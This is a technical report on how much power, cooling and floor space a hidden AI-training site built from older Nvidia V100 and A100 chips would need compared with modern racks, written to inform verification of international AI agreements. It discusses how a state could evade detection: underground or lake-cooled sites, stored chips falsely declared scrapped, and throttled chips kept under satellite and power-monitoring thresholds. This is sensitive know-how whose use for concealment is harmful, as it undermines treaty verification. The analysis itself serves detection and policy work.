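# The electricity and floor space needed to match modern AI compute with V100 and A100 chips

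## Old chips, electricity and the search for hidden computing sites

Developers train large artificial intelligence (AI) models on thousands of specialized chips, which run together for weeks or months in data centers that provide electricity and cooling. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit this training, usually by capping the computation used to train each model or by requiring states to announce large training runs beforehand, but none of these agreements is in force.

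A state could cheat on an agreement of this kind by declaring some of its data centers, opening them to inspectors, and training a forbidden model somewhere else. It might well use chips several years old, because those are easier to keep out of official records than new ones. But older chips do less work per watt and per square meter, so the hidden site would need more electricity, more cooling and a larger building than an equally powerful site with current chips. How much more it would need affects whether anyone would find it.

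### What a verifier has to find

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sketches an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size and accept monitoring of it. A joint secretariat would verify compliance by comparing operators' records with chip inventories and asking for access where the evidence looked wrong. Records and inventories help only with computing that the verifier knows about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore divide verification into two tasks: confirming what states say about their declared computing, and confirming that they have no undeclared computing, whether inside known data centers or in hidden ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats detecting such "dark compute" as a critical challenge for these agreements.

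Daley uses the nuclear test ban as a precedent. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. In early 1963 Khrushchev proposed three a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Without a reliable way to find hidden sites from outside, negotiators of an AI agreement would face much the same choice between intrusive inspections and a gap in coverage.

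*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations and gives examples of how a state might evade each one.

| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Nobody's | Underground sites; hidden cooling, such as pumping heat into a lake |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody's | Secrecy; a very small staff |
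| Energy monitoring | Nobody's | Masked consumption; a data center inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Nobody's | Chips made at home; older chips |
| Financial intelligence | Nobody's | Shell companies |
| Data center inspections | The inspected state's | Concealed hardware; doctored logs |
| Chip factory inspections | The inspected state's | Concealed production |
| AI developer inspections | The inspected state's | Concealed code; work in an unregistered organisation |
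| Chip location tracking | Chip makers' | Altered chips; false locations |
| Chip-based reporting | Chip makers' | Altered firmware; training spread over many sites |

Remote sensing uses satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, which may show cooling units or waste heat. Energy monitoring looks for the power consumption of a large cluster of chips, either in grid data obtained by espionage or with measuring devices. A bigger site should be easier to find with either method. Because old chips need more electricity and floor space for the same compute, a state that uses them to get past customs records may become more exposed to satellites and electricity meters.

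Most later proposals kept the two methods. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tabulated eight proposals, including the one by Wasil and colleagues, and found satellite surveillance in six and power monitoring in five. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods such as monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. How much can be learned from electricity records is also disputed.

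### Why a state might keep old chips in reserve

These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, has released a new generation every two or three years: the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022, the GB200 in 2024 and Vera Rubin in 2026. The GB200 is a module that joins two GPUs to one general-purpose processor. Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet that holds 36 of these modules, or 72 GPUs, reasonably represents modern equipment.

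Old chips appeal to a cheat because the most promising controls apply to new ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. Tracking from the factory onwards works for future chips, but for a V100 bought in 2018, the verifier has to reconstruct the trail from sales records and declarations, which have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for.

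Old chips also lack the security features needed to report their location or activity. Wasil and colleagues call this the problem of "legacy hardware" and suggest retrofitting the chips or phasing them out. A state can evade a phase-out by storing chips in a warehouse and claiming to have scrapped them.

The most detailed draft treaty on the subject, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would treat broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction. It would require states to move any group of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The memory limit would cover old chips in smaller numbers than the computing limit would. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so 17 A100s with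 80 gigabytes each, or 41 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, would exceed the limit regardless of their speed.

Old chips can still do serious work. *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (2019) found the V100 near the top for energy efficiency in most of its tests, with energy consumption up to 5.2 times lower than that of other GPUs of the day. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cluster that probably trained GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at 25,000 A100s. A state with a similar number in storage would have a valuable asset if it could power them without being detected.

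### Units of compute and power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them that a chip performs each second. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so they must be compared using the same number format. The figures here are peak rates for 16-bit numbers. They are also "dense" rates, which exclude the speedup some chips get by skipping zeros. One H100 performs about 989 trillion FLOP/s by this measure, and this report uses that rate as a unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4 cluster of 25,000 A100s had a peak of about 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about 7,600 H100e. A matched fleet is a set of older chips with the same total peak as a given set of modern ones, so those 25,000 A100s are a matched fleet for about 7,600 H100s.

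No training run achieves a chip's peak FLOP/s, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Scher and colleagues regard 50% as realistic but optimistic. They calculate that at this utilization, 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers (which doubles their speed) would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which their draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which it prohibits a run. The GPT-4 cluster, working with 16-bit numbers at the same utilization, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

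A server's rated power, stated by its manufacturer, is the most it can draw continuously. Suppose a server rated at 10 kilowatts (kW) draws 8 kW on a real job. A thousand of these servers would have an IT power, meaning the power drawn by the computing equipment alone, of 8 megawatts (MW). The site needs more than that because cooling uses electricity and transformers lose some. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total site power divided by IT power, so with a PUE of 1.4 the site would draw 11.2 MW. If all the power went to the computing equipment, the PUE would be 1. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) lists overhead above 1.1 among the causes of large energy losses in current AI training.

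Floor space depends on the number of racks, the standard cabinets that hold servers. Epoch AI gives 10 kW as a common figure for a rack in a non-AI data center and over 100 kW for an NVL72 rack, which is a little over two meters tall and takes up about half a square meter of floor. The thousand servers would fill a thousand racks at 10 kW each, or a hundred racks at 100 kW each if the cooling system could remove the heat.

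### From compute to site power

One relation connects these quantities:

site power = (compute required ÷ FLOP/s per watt of the server) × PUE

The compute required is a peak rate that depends on how much work the state wants done and how soon. A run of 10^25 FLOP finished in 100 days must average about 1.2 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, that takes a peak of 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 2,900 H100e. If the older chips reach only 30% utilization, the requirement rises to about 3,900 H100e.

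The efficiency term refers to the whole server, because processors, memory, fans and network cards draw power as well as the GPUs. Dividing a chip's speed by its own wattage would overstate the efficiency of any server with a lot of other equipment.

Suppose a site must supply 10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100e. In this example, which uses round invented figures, new servers deliver 10^12 FLOP/s per watt in a building with a PUE of 1.2, so the site has an IT power of 10 MW and draws 12 MW in all. Old servers deliver a quarter as much per watt in a building with a PUE of 1.5, so their site has an IT power of 40 MW and draws 60 MW. The old site needs five times the power because its servers use four times as much and its higher PUE multiplies that difference by 1.25.

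People usually compare old and new chips at equal compute, where the old chips need more power. A state can also hold power fixed and accept less compute.

| | New servers | Old servers, same compute | Old servers, same site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute (FLOP/s) | 10^19 | 10^19 | 2 × 10^18 |
| IT power | 10 MW | 40 MW | 8 MW |
| Site power | 12 MW | 60 MW | 12 MW |
| Time for a run that takes the new site 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 500 days |
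| Electricity for that run | 29 GWh | 144 GWh | 144 GWh |

(The table assumes equal utilization throughout. A gigawatt-hour, GWh, is a thousand megawatts for one hour.)

The last row shows that old chips use the same extra energy whether the state chooses to do the work quickly, at a site that draws five times as much power as a modern one, or slowly, at a site that draws no more than a modern one. Published measurements are often of energy, so they don't show how much power a site would draw. For instance, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that training the language model BERT once used 146 kWh on a server with four A100s and 368 kWh on one with four RTX 8000s, a less efficient Nvidia chip. The RTX 8000 server used 2.5 times as much energy, but the difference in power could be larger or smaller, depending on how long each server took.

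Waiting 500 days means keeping the secret for that long, and a state that wants a model before its rivals may not have the time. A fleet of old chips also needs enough memory to hold the model, which limits how small it can be. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) found that, for this reason, running finished models often took twice as many V100s as A100s, and that the V100s were slower and more expensive. Training needs more memory than running a finished model, so memory should limit it at least as much.

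A verifier can use the same relation in reverse, to estimate compute from electricity use. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a reasonably accurate measurement of a data center's energy use would give an approximate number of FLOP, but caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The conversion depends on the chips' FLOP/s per watt, and the verifier may not know which chips a hidden site contains. Under the invented figures, a site drawing 60 MW could provide 10^19 FLOP/s with old chips or 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s with new ones.

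Detection thresholds have the same ambiguity. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centers above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 H100e. That is about right for H100s. In the invented example, a state that kept its old servers just under 10 MW would have about 1,700 H100e, and a state that wanted 10,000 H100e would need nearly 60 MW.

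## Compute per watt and per rack according to the manufacturers

In the invented example, old servers did a quarter as much work per watt as new ones. Nvidia's published ratings give similar ratios for real machines. At maximum rated power, an NVL72 does about 3.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as a server of A100s and about 4.8 times as much as a server of V100s. Per rack, it does roughly 18 times as much as A100 servers and 45 times as much as V100 servers.

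The table compares six chips, each in a server that Nvidia designed for it. DGX is Nvidia's name for its own eight-GPU servers. The B200 and GB200 both belong to the Blackwell generation, but the B200 fits ordinary air-cooled servers. An NVL72 is a single server that fills a whole rack.

| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | GB200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
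| Rated power per chip (W) | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,800–2,300 |
| **Chip, trillion FLOP/s per watt** | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 2.08 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Server | DGX-1 | DGX A100 | DGX H100 | DGX B200 | NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| Peak per server (quadrillion FLOP/s) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 18 | 180 | 288 |
| Rated power per server (kW) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 14.3 | 120–140 | 190–230 |
| Chips' share of server power | 69% | 49% | 55% | 56% | 62–72% | 68–72% |
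| **Server, trillion FLOP/s per watt** | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Servers per rack | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Peak per rack (quadrillion FLOP/s)** | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 | 180 | 288 |

The chip speeds come from Nvidia's datasheets, including Nvidia (2019) for the V100 and Nvidia (2021) for the A100, or from vendors' copies of its figures. They are for the versions that mount directly on a server board, which suit large training runs best because they have the fastest links to other chips. Nvidia rates the DGX B200 at about 14.3 kW. For the three older DGX servers, the table uses commonly quoted maximum power ratings.

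Rack power is less certain. Nvidia's specifications for the NVL72 give no figure. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, a blog post from valley.town, estimates 120 to 140 kW, which is consistent with Epoch AI's "over 100 kW". The ratios here use 130 kW. For Vera Rubin, the cloud company Spheron traces the widely repeated figures of 190 and 230 kW to a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. They are plausible, since Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes cooling equipment sized for 227 kW per rack. The power of the chip itself is also uncertain. Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts in some performance projections, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports an increase to 2,300 watts.

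Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) also calculates efficiency from rated power. It describes this method as too rough for exact comparisons but a fair approximation for AI chips, because operators run them almost continuously.

### Sparse ratings

For chips from the A100 onwards, Nvidia often publishes a "sparse" rating that is twice the dense one. It applies when two of every four weights in a model are zero, and Nvidia counts the operations the chip skips as if it had done them.

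Training seldom meets this condition because the weights change throughout a run, and developers usually learn which ones they can set to zero only after the model is finished. Nvidia wrote that on the A100, sparsity "more readily benefits AI inference" (running a finished model), though it added that training could benefit too. The V100 has no sparsity feature, so comparing its rating with the sparse rating of an NVL72 would double the gap in compute per watt from 4.8 to 9.7 times. A verifier who relied on the higher figure would expect a hidden V100 site to be twice as large as it needed to be.

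Sparse and dense ratings are easy to confuse because Nvidia does not label its figures consistently. In its datasheet for the DGX A100, Nvidia advertised "5 petaFLOPS AI", or 5 quadrillion FLOP/s, which is the sparse rating of eight A100s. Nvidia's H100 page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and only a footnote in the datasheet explains that the speed without sparsity is half that. Nvidia gives the GB200 NVL72 a sparse 16-bit rating of 360 quadrillion FLOP/s, but gives its successor, Vera Rubin, a dense rating of 288 quadrillion. Comparing those two numbers directly makes the newer rack look 20% slower, although its dense rating is 60% higher.

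The factor of two comes from the design of the chips. In slides for a chip designers' conference, Tirumala and Wong (2024) reported that each processing block in the H100's generation can do 2,048 dense or 4,096 sparse 16-bit multiplications per clock cycle, and that each block in Blackwell can do 4,096 dense or 8,192 sparse.

### Why the server gap differs from the chip gap

A GB200 chip does 5.0 times as much per watt as a V100 and 2.7 times as much as an A100. When the comparison covers complete servers, the V100's disadvantage shrinks slightly, to 4.8 times, but the A100's grows to 3.6. The reason is that a server's efficiency equals its chips' efficiency multiplied by the chips' share of the server's power:

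server FLOP/s per watt = chip FLOP/s per watt × (chip power ÷ server power)

The eight A100s in a DGX A100 account for 3.2 kW of the server's 6.5 kW maximum draw, or 49%. The eight V100s in a DGX-1 account for 69%. The DGX-1 was a simpler server, with its GPUs wired directly to one another. The DGX A100 connected its GPUs through dedicated switch chips and had larger processors and more network adapters.

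A larger share of an NVL72's power goes to its GPUs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-spec Blackwell B200 AI GPU uses 1200W of power* breaks down the 2,700 watts of a GB200 module into 2,400 for the two GPUs and 300 for the processor and its connections. Thirty-six modules use 97 kW, which leaves some 33 kW of a 130 kW rack for switches, power conversion and other components. Liquid cooling also removes most of the need for fans. The DGX B200's chips do slightly more compute per watt than the NVL72's, but the complete server does less per watt than the complete rack because 6.3 of its 14.3 kW goes to parts other than the GPUs.

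Server power ratings allow for every component running at full power at once, which seldom happens, so the DGX A100's rating probably overstates the power it draws in use, because it has so many extra components. A state could also build servers with fewer extra components around its stored A100s. The 3.6 figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

A state could make its V100s more efficient by slowing them down. Nvidia's V100 datasheet describes a "maximum efficiency mode" with up to 80% of the performance at half the power. That would raise the chip's efficiency from 0.42 to 0.67 trillion FLOP/s per watt. The server would gain less, because its other components would still draw about 1.1 kW. With eight V100s at 150 watts each, a DGX-1 would draw 2.3 kW and deliver 0.8 quadrillion FLOP/s, and the NVL72's advantage in compute per watt would shrink from 4.8 to 4.0 times.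 Nvidia claimed that the mode could yield up to 40% more compute within a rack's existing power budget, which would shrink the advantage to 3.5 times. The state would need 25% more chips to keep the same total speed, but old chips may be its most plentiful resource.

Modern chips also become more efficient at lower power. The B100, a version of the B200 limited to 700 watts, has a dense rating of about 1.75 quadrillion FLOP/s, according to the server vendor Exxact. That is 2.5 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 2.25 trillion for the B200. If the V100 and the modern chips were both run at lower power, much of the V100's relative improvement would disappear.

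The A100 also comes as a card for a standard expansion slot. Nvidia gives the 40-gigabyte card the same peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s at 250 watts instead of 400. That is 1.25 trillion FLOP/s per watt, nearly as much as an H100, but the silicon is the same, so a card limited to 250 watts probably can't sustain that peak. Cards also exchange data more slowly. Apart from a bridge that joins them in pairs, they communicate at 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the board-mounted version, which is a disadvantage in any training run that spreads one model over many chips.

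For the newest equipment, compute per watt depends heavily on what the power figure includes. Nvidia describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and a dense 16-bit peak of 160 quintillion (1.6 × 10^20) FLOP/s. This is 1.6 trillion FLOP/s per watt for the whole site, more than the racks alone achieve at their maximum ratings, so Nvidia must be assuming that the GPUs run below those ratings. Supermicro's blueprint allows 5 MW for 1,152 of the same GPUs, or 0.9 trillion FLOP/s per watt. Estimates of a site's compute could therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 even when its power supply and exact chip model are known.

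### From servers to racks

A rack of four DGX A100s provides 4 × 2.5 = 10 quadrillion FLOP/s, and a rack of four DGX-1s provides 4 quadrillion. One NVL72 provides 180 quadrillion, so a state would need 18 racks of A100 servers or 45 racks of V100 servers to match it.

These ratios are much larger than the ratios of power because an NVL72 also packs far more power into a cabinet. Four DGX A100s are rated at 26 kW in total, a fifth of the NVL72's 130 kW. Four DGX-1s are rated at 14 kW, about a ninth. The rack gap is the product of the efficiency gap and the gap in power per rack:

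| | Efficiency gap | Gap in power per rack | Rack gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 against DGX A100 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 18 |
| NVL72 against DGX-1 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 45 |

The chips largely determine the efficiency gap, but the operator chooses how much power to put in each rack. At the common 10 kW per rack, a cabinet could hold only one DGX A100 or two DGX-1s, and matching one NVL72 would take 72 of the A100 cabinets or 90 of the DGX-1 cabinets. With better cooling, an operator could fit seven DGX A100s in a standard rack, since each occupies six of its 42 height units, and the gap would fall to about 10. The builders of the Summit supercomputer packed V100s much more densely than four DGX-1s to a rack. The ratios of 18 and 45 therefore assume conventional racks, and a state trying to keep its building small could improve on both.

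In its marketing, Nvidia (2025) equated one GB200 NVL72 with 65 racks of air-cooled H100 servers and claimed 25 times the energy efficiency. On dense 16-bit ratings, however, one NVL72 matches between five and six racks of four DGX H100s and does about 1.8 times as much computation per watt. Nvidia's figures are projections for one task, in which a model with 1.8 trillion parameters answers users in real time. The model is a mixture of experts, so only some of its parts work on any given word, and the parts must exchange data constantly. The NVL72 carries this data over fast links within one rack, while the H100 servers depend on a slower network. The GB200's chips also support a 4-bit number format that the H100 lacks.

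A verifier concerned with training should disregard the 25-fold figure. Nvidia projected that, on about 32,000 GPUs, the GB200 would train a model of the same size four times as fast as the H100. An NVL72 has about 1.4 times the rated power per GPU of a DGX H100, so a fourfold speedup would mean about 2.8 times as much work per watt. That is more than the 1.8 times implied by peak ratings, which measure arithmetic and omit the advantages of faster links and memory.

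### Testing the trend of 40% a year

Analysts often estimate the penalty for old hardware from a trend instead of looking up each chip, but this overstates the V100's penalty about twofold. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips has historically doubled every two years. At 40% a year, the improvement over the seven years from the V100 to the GB200 would be 10.5 times. The actual improvement was 5.0 times, or 26% a year. With the B200 instead of the GB200, it was 5.4 times, or 27% a year.

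No single step between generations reached 40% a year either.

| Step | Years | Improvement per watt | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 3 | 1.9 times | 23% |
| A100 to H100 | 2 | 1.8 times | 35% |
| H100 to GB200 | 2 | 1.5 times | 21% |

Epoch AI's trend includes other companies' chips, but Nvidia does not seem to have fallen behind them. The most efficient 16-bit chip that Epoch AI named in October 2024 was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, which is also five times the V100's figure.

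The explanation more likely lies at the start of the period. Projecting back from the MTIA at 40% growth a year gives 0.2 trillion FLOP/s per watt for 2017, and the V100 had twice that. The V100 was Nvidia's first chip with tensor cores, circuits dedicated to multiplying grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training. Nvidia claimed 12 times as many tensor FLOP/s for training as the previous generation had, at the same 300-watt rating. A comparison that starts with the V100 leaves out this jump, while a trend that includes earlier hardware captures some of it.

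Epoch AI's 2023 report supports this reading. It found that efficiency with ordinary 32-bit numbers doubled every 3.0 years across 43 AI chips. At that rate, efficiency would improve fivefold in seven years, almost exactly the improvement in the table. The report also estimated that moving from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit tensor cores had raised peak speed about eightfold on average, and about 15 times on the H100. Progress within one number format has been fairly slow, and a good deal of the faster long-run trend probably comes from changes of format and circuitry.

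A rate of 40% a year is therefore too fast by a factor of two for estimating the V100 penalty. It is also misleading for projecting the 16-bit penalty beyond 2024. Nvidia rates the GB300 NVL72 at 360 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP/s with sparsity, the same as its predecessor, the GB200 NVL72. Vera Rubin is faster, but if the estimates of its rack power are right, it does no more 16-bit work per watt than the GB200. Nvidia has recently focused on smaller number formats.

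### The effect of 8-bit arithmetic

Smaller number formats save memory as well as time. They are difficult to use in training because some of the numbers are very small and others are large. Floating-point formats handle this range by storing a scale with each number. Integer formats space their values evenly, so they either round the small numbers to zero or cannot represent the large ones.

The V100's tensor cores support only FP16, a 16-bit format, according to a table from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory. The A100 added several other formats, including BF16, which also has 16 bits but covers a wider range of magnitudes and so makes training more stable. The A100 can also do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but only on integers, which Epoch AI describes as a format for some kinds of inference. The H100 added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic,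 or FP8.

On every chip since then, FP8 is at least twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If a state with modern chips trains in FP8 and a state with old ones must use 16 bits, the gap grows by the same factor. The ratios below use rack powers of 130 kW for the GB200 version and 210 kW for Vera Rubin.

| Modern rack and format | Dense peak (quadrillion FLOP/s) | Work per watt against DGX A100 at 16 bits | Against DGX-1 at 16 bits |
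|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72, 16-bit | 180 | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| GB200 NVL72, 8-bit | 360 | 7.2 times | 9.7 times |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 16-bit | 288 | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 8-bit | 1,260 | 16 times | 21 times |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 4-bit | 2,520 | 31 times | 42 times |

The figures in the lower rows would apply only if a run could do all its arithmetic in the smaller format, and real runs can't. Tirumala and Wong list problems with low precision, including a narrow range, rounding noise and model layers that are more sensitive to it than others. Developers keep the sensitive parts of a run in larger formats.

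Nvidia's own projections suggest that only part of the H100's gain in peak speed carries over to training. Nvidia expected H100s using FP8 to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, up to four times as fast as the same number of A100s. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's when both use 16-bit numbers, and 6.3 times when the H100 uses FP8 and the A100 uses 16-bit numbers. The projected speedup is much closer to 3.2, even though the H100s in the projection also had a faster network.

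With that figure and the fourfold gain Nvidia projected from the H100 to the GB200, a GB200 chip would be 16 times as fast as an A100. An NVL72 has 2.2 times the rated power of a DGX A100 per GPU, so the gain per watt would be 7.2 times, the same as in the 8-bit row of the table. This estimate multiplies two best cases for different models, and both come from the company selling the chips. A factor of 7 is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the A100's disadvantage in training against a GB200-generation rack than as a typical value.

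For each quadrillion FLOP/s, a DGX-1 needs 3.5 kW and a DGX A100 needs 2.6 kW, whatever format other states use. An NVL72 needs about 0.7 kW at 16 bits and half that at 8 bits. If an agreement counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, as Scher and colleagues did when they calculated how quickly 16 H100s would reach their threshold, the 8-bit format widens the gap by letting a site with modern chips shrink, while a site with V100s or A100s stays the same size.

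## Power drawn in real training runs and supercomputers

Servers seldom reach their rated power or peak speed, so operating records are a better guide to a hidden site than datasheets. The few published records support the power ratios calculated from rated figures fairly well. For the same peak speed, V100 servers draw about five times as much power as an NVL72, and A100 servers draw three to four times as much. Whole training runs are harder to compare because much of the improvement since 2020 came from software.

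### Computation per joule

Dividing the computation in a training run by the energy it used gives FLOP per joule. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same unit as FLOP/s per watt.

The best record for the V100 comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put its energy use at 1,287 MWh. OpenAI had measured most of the inputs itself. The run used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, and each drew 330 watts on average, including its share of the server's other parts. The data center had a PUE of 1.10. A megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules, so the division is:

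3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 4.63 × 10^12 joules = 68 billion FLOP per joule

For the A100, the usual example is BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that a research collaboration trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay in 2022. *BLOOM* (2022) gives its energy use as 433 MWh. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) calculated this figure by multiplying 1,082,990 GPU-hours by the A100's rated 400 watts, rather than by metering the power drawn. The result leaves out cooling and the rest of the server, both of which the GPT-3 figure includes, so comparing the two overstates the A100's advantage over the V100.

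Many published energy figures are calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by the power of each GPU. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of its models, also multiplies by PUE, and applies the formula to other developers' models as well. *BLOOM* lists 324 MWh for OPT, an earlier Meta model, which matches what 992 A100s would use in 34 days at 400 watts each.

Luccioni and colleagues metered the A100 section of Jean Zay at 200 kW during training. Networking, storage and cooling drew 27 kW, the idle servers added 64 kW, and running the training code added another 109 kW. The run's GPU-hours equal 2,820 hours on 384 GPUs, so at 200 kW it used 564 MWh. Luccioni and colleagues estimate about 690 MWh because they add the metered idle and infrastructure energy to the 433 MWh calculated from the chips' rated power. This counts the GPUs' idle power twice, since the rating already includes it.

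The computation used to train BLOOM has to be estimated. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) the model reads, and BLOOM read about 366 billion tokens. That comes to 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than GPT-3's training took.

A training run can draw less power if it is spread over more time. GPT-3's site drew about 3.6 MW for 15 days, while BLOOM's drew 0.2 MW for 118 days. A state willing to wait four months could do a GPT-3-sized run on about 0.2 MW, the power supply of a large supermarket.

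Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 H100s, was roughly a hundred times larger. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports tests of the same model on up to 2,304 H100s and estimates 8.8 joules per token, including cooling, at 54% utilization. Each token takes 2.43 trillion FLOP, so the H100s did 276 billion FLOP per joule. Meta's run reached only 41% utilization, which would lower this to 210 billion at the same power.

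Their power figure is probably too high. It implies about 1,900 watts per GPU, while an H100's share of a DGX H100's maximum rating is under 1,300 watts. Firmus' *MLPerf Training V4.0* reports a metered result verified by MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf benchmarks. An eight-GPU server drew 6.9 kW from the supply, or about 870 watts per GPU, while adapting a finished model to a new task. The GPUs were probably H100s, the leading chips at the time. Adding a fifth for cooling and losses brings the figure to 1,040 watts per GPU, at which Meta's run would have achieved 390 billion FLOP per joule.

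| Run | Computation (FLOP) | Energy (joules) | Billion FLOP per joule | Basis of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, V100 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 4.63 × 10^12 | 68 | Measured average power × hours × PUE |
| BLOOM, A100 | 3.87 × 10^23 | 1.56 × 10^12 | 248 | Rated chip power × hours |
| BLOOM, A100 | 3.87 × 10^23 | 2.03 × 10^12 | 191 | Metered cluster power × hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, H100 | 3.65 × 10^25 | 1.74 × 10^14 | 210 | Patel and Nishball's estimate, at Meta's utilization |
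| Llama 3.1 405B, H100 | 3.65 × 10^25 | 0.94 × 10^14 | 390 | Power metered on Firmus's server, at Meta's utilization |

The A100s did 2.8 times as much work per joule as the V100s, based on the metered figure for BLOOM. Their servers' ratings give a ratio of only 1.3.

### How much is software

The gap is wider than the chips' ratings imply, partly because GPT-3's training run used a smaller share of its chips' peak speed than BLOOM's did. OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per V100, or 20% of the peak. BLOOM's A100s averaged about 99 trillion FLOP/s over the whole run, or 32% of their peak. This difference in utilization accounts for a factor of 1.6, and the hardware and buildings account for the remaining factor of 1.7.

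An estimate that ignores utilization can be badly wrong. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimated GPT-3's energy from datasheets alone. It assumed that each V100 drew its rated power and ran at a peak of 130 trillion FLOP/s, which is the figure for a slightly faster card. With that card's rating of 250 watts, the method gives about 189 MWh, a seventh of the energy that OpenAI's measurements imply. Utilization can also change which chip is more efficient. Patterson and colleagues found that the V100 had 1.5 times the efficiency of Google's TPU v3 on paper, but that the TPU v3 did twice as much per watt in the large language models they examined.

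Utilization depends heavily on the age of the software. Patel and Nishball tested GPT-3 training on the same 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software, and utilization at 16 bits rose from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024. OpenAI trained GPT-3 when nobody had much experience with models of that size, so V100s could probably do better than 20% today. If they reached 40%, they would achieve about 140 billion FLOP per joule, and a verifier who estimated the power of a hidden V100 site by scaling up GPT-3's 1,287 MWh would get twice the true figure.

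However, V100s would not benefit from all the later software, because some of the H100's improvement came from code that uses instructions older chips lack. Nvidia also dropped support for the V100 from its main programming toolkit in 2025, so a state would have to maintain older versions of the toolkit or write its own code.

Smaller number formats also gain less in practice than their peak speeds suggest. In Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 tests, 8-bit arithmetic reduced the energy per token from 3.63 to 2.46 joules. The H100's peak speed doubles at 8 bits, but it did only 1.5 times as much work per joule because its utilization fell to 39.5%. If the same holds for the GB200, training in 8 bits would increase its rated advantage over the A100 from 3.6 to about 5.3 times, rather than 7.2.

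### Actual draw compared with ratings

The A100 servers used to train *BLOOM* drew 173 kW, or about 450 watts per GPU, excluding networking, storage and cooling. By comparison, the maximum rating of a DGX A100 is about 810 watts per GPU.

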